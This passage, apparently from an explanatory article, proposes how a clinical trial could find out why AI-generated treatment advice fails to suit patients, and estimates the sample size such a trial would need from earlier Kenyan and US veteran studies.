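The Kenyan trial measured outcomes but did not record why advice failed to suit a patient. A trial could do both by interviewing a sample of patients after their visits about circumstances that might affect the plan. The interviewer should not know whether the clinician had the tool. Researchers could compare the interview with the patient's record, the text the model received and a recording of the visit to work out who had known each deciding fact at the time.

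| Who or what held the deciding fact | What might have helped |
|---|---|
| It was in the model's input | A model that makes better use of its input |
| It was on record but not in the input | Better retrieval |
| The clinician knew it and did not type it | A clinician who checks the advice against it |
| Only the patient knew it | A question to the patient |
| Nobody knew it | An examination or a test |

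If most of the facts fell in the third row, the case for human review would be much stronger. If most fell in the fourth, a clinician who reviewed the advice without talking to the patient again would miss them too. The trial could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to work with no tool, a tool that comments on the plan, or a tool that also suggests a question for the patient.

The number of patients the trial would need depends on the outcome it measures. According to the Kenyan researchers, detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial measuring a more common outcome would need far fewer. In the study of US veterans described earlier, doctors took account of the patient's circumstances in 59% of cases. The original problem improved in 71% of those cases and 46% of the others.

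If a tool raised that share to 79%, and the whole difference in outcomes came from the plan, the proportion of problems that improve would rise from about 61% to 66%. A trial comparing two groups would need about 4,400 patients with a relevant circumstance to detect that rise, given the usual statistical standards and the Kenyan trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician. If half of all patients had such a circumstance, the trial would need about 8,800 patients, slightly fewer than the Kenyan trial enrolled. It would need more if the plan accounted for only part of the difference among the veterans, which is quite likely. Some patients would also keep the deciding fact from the interviewer, as they had from the clinician.
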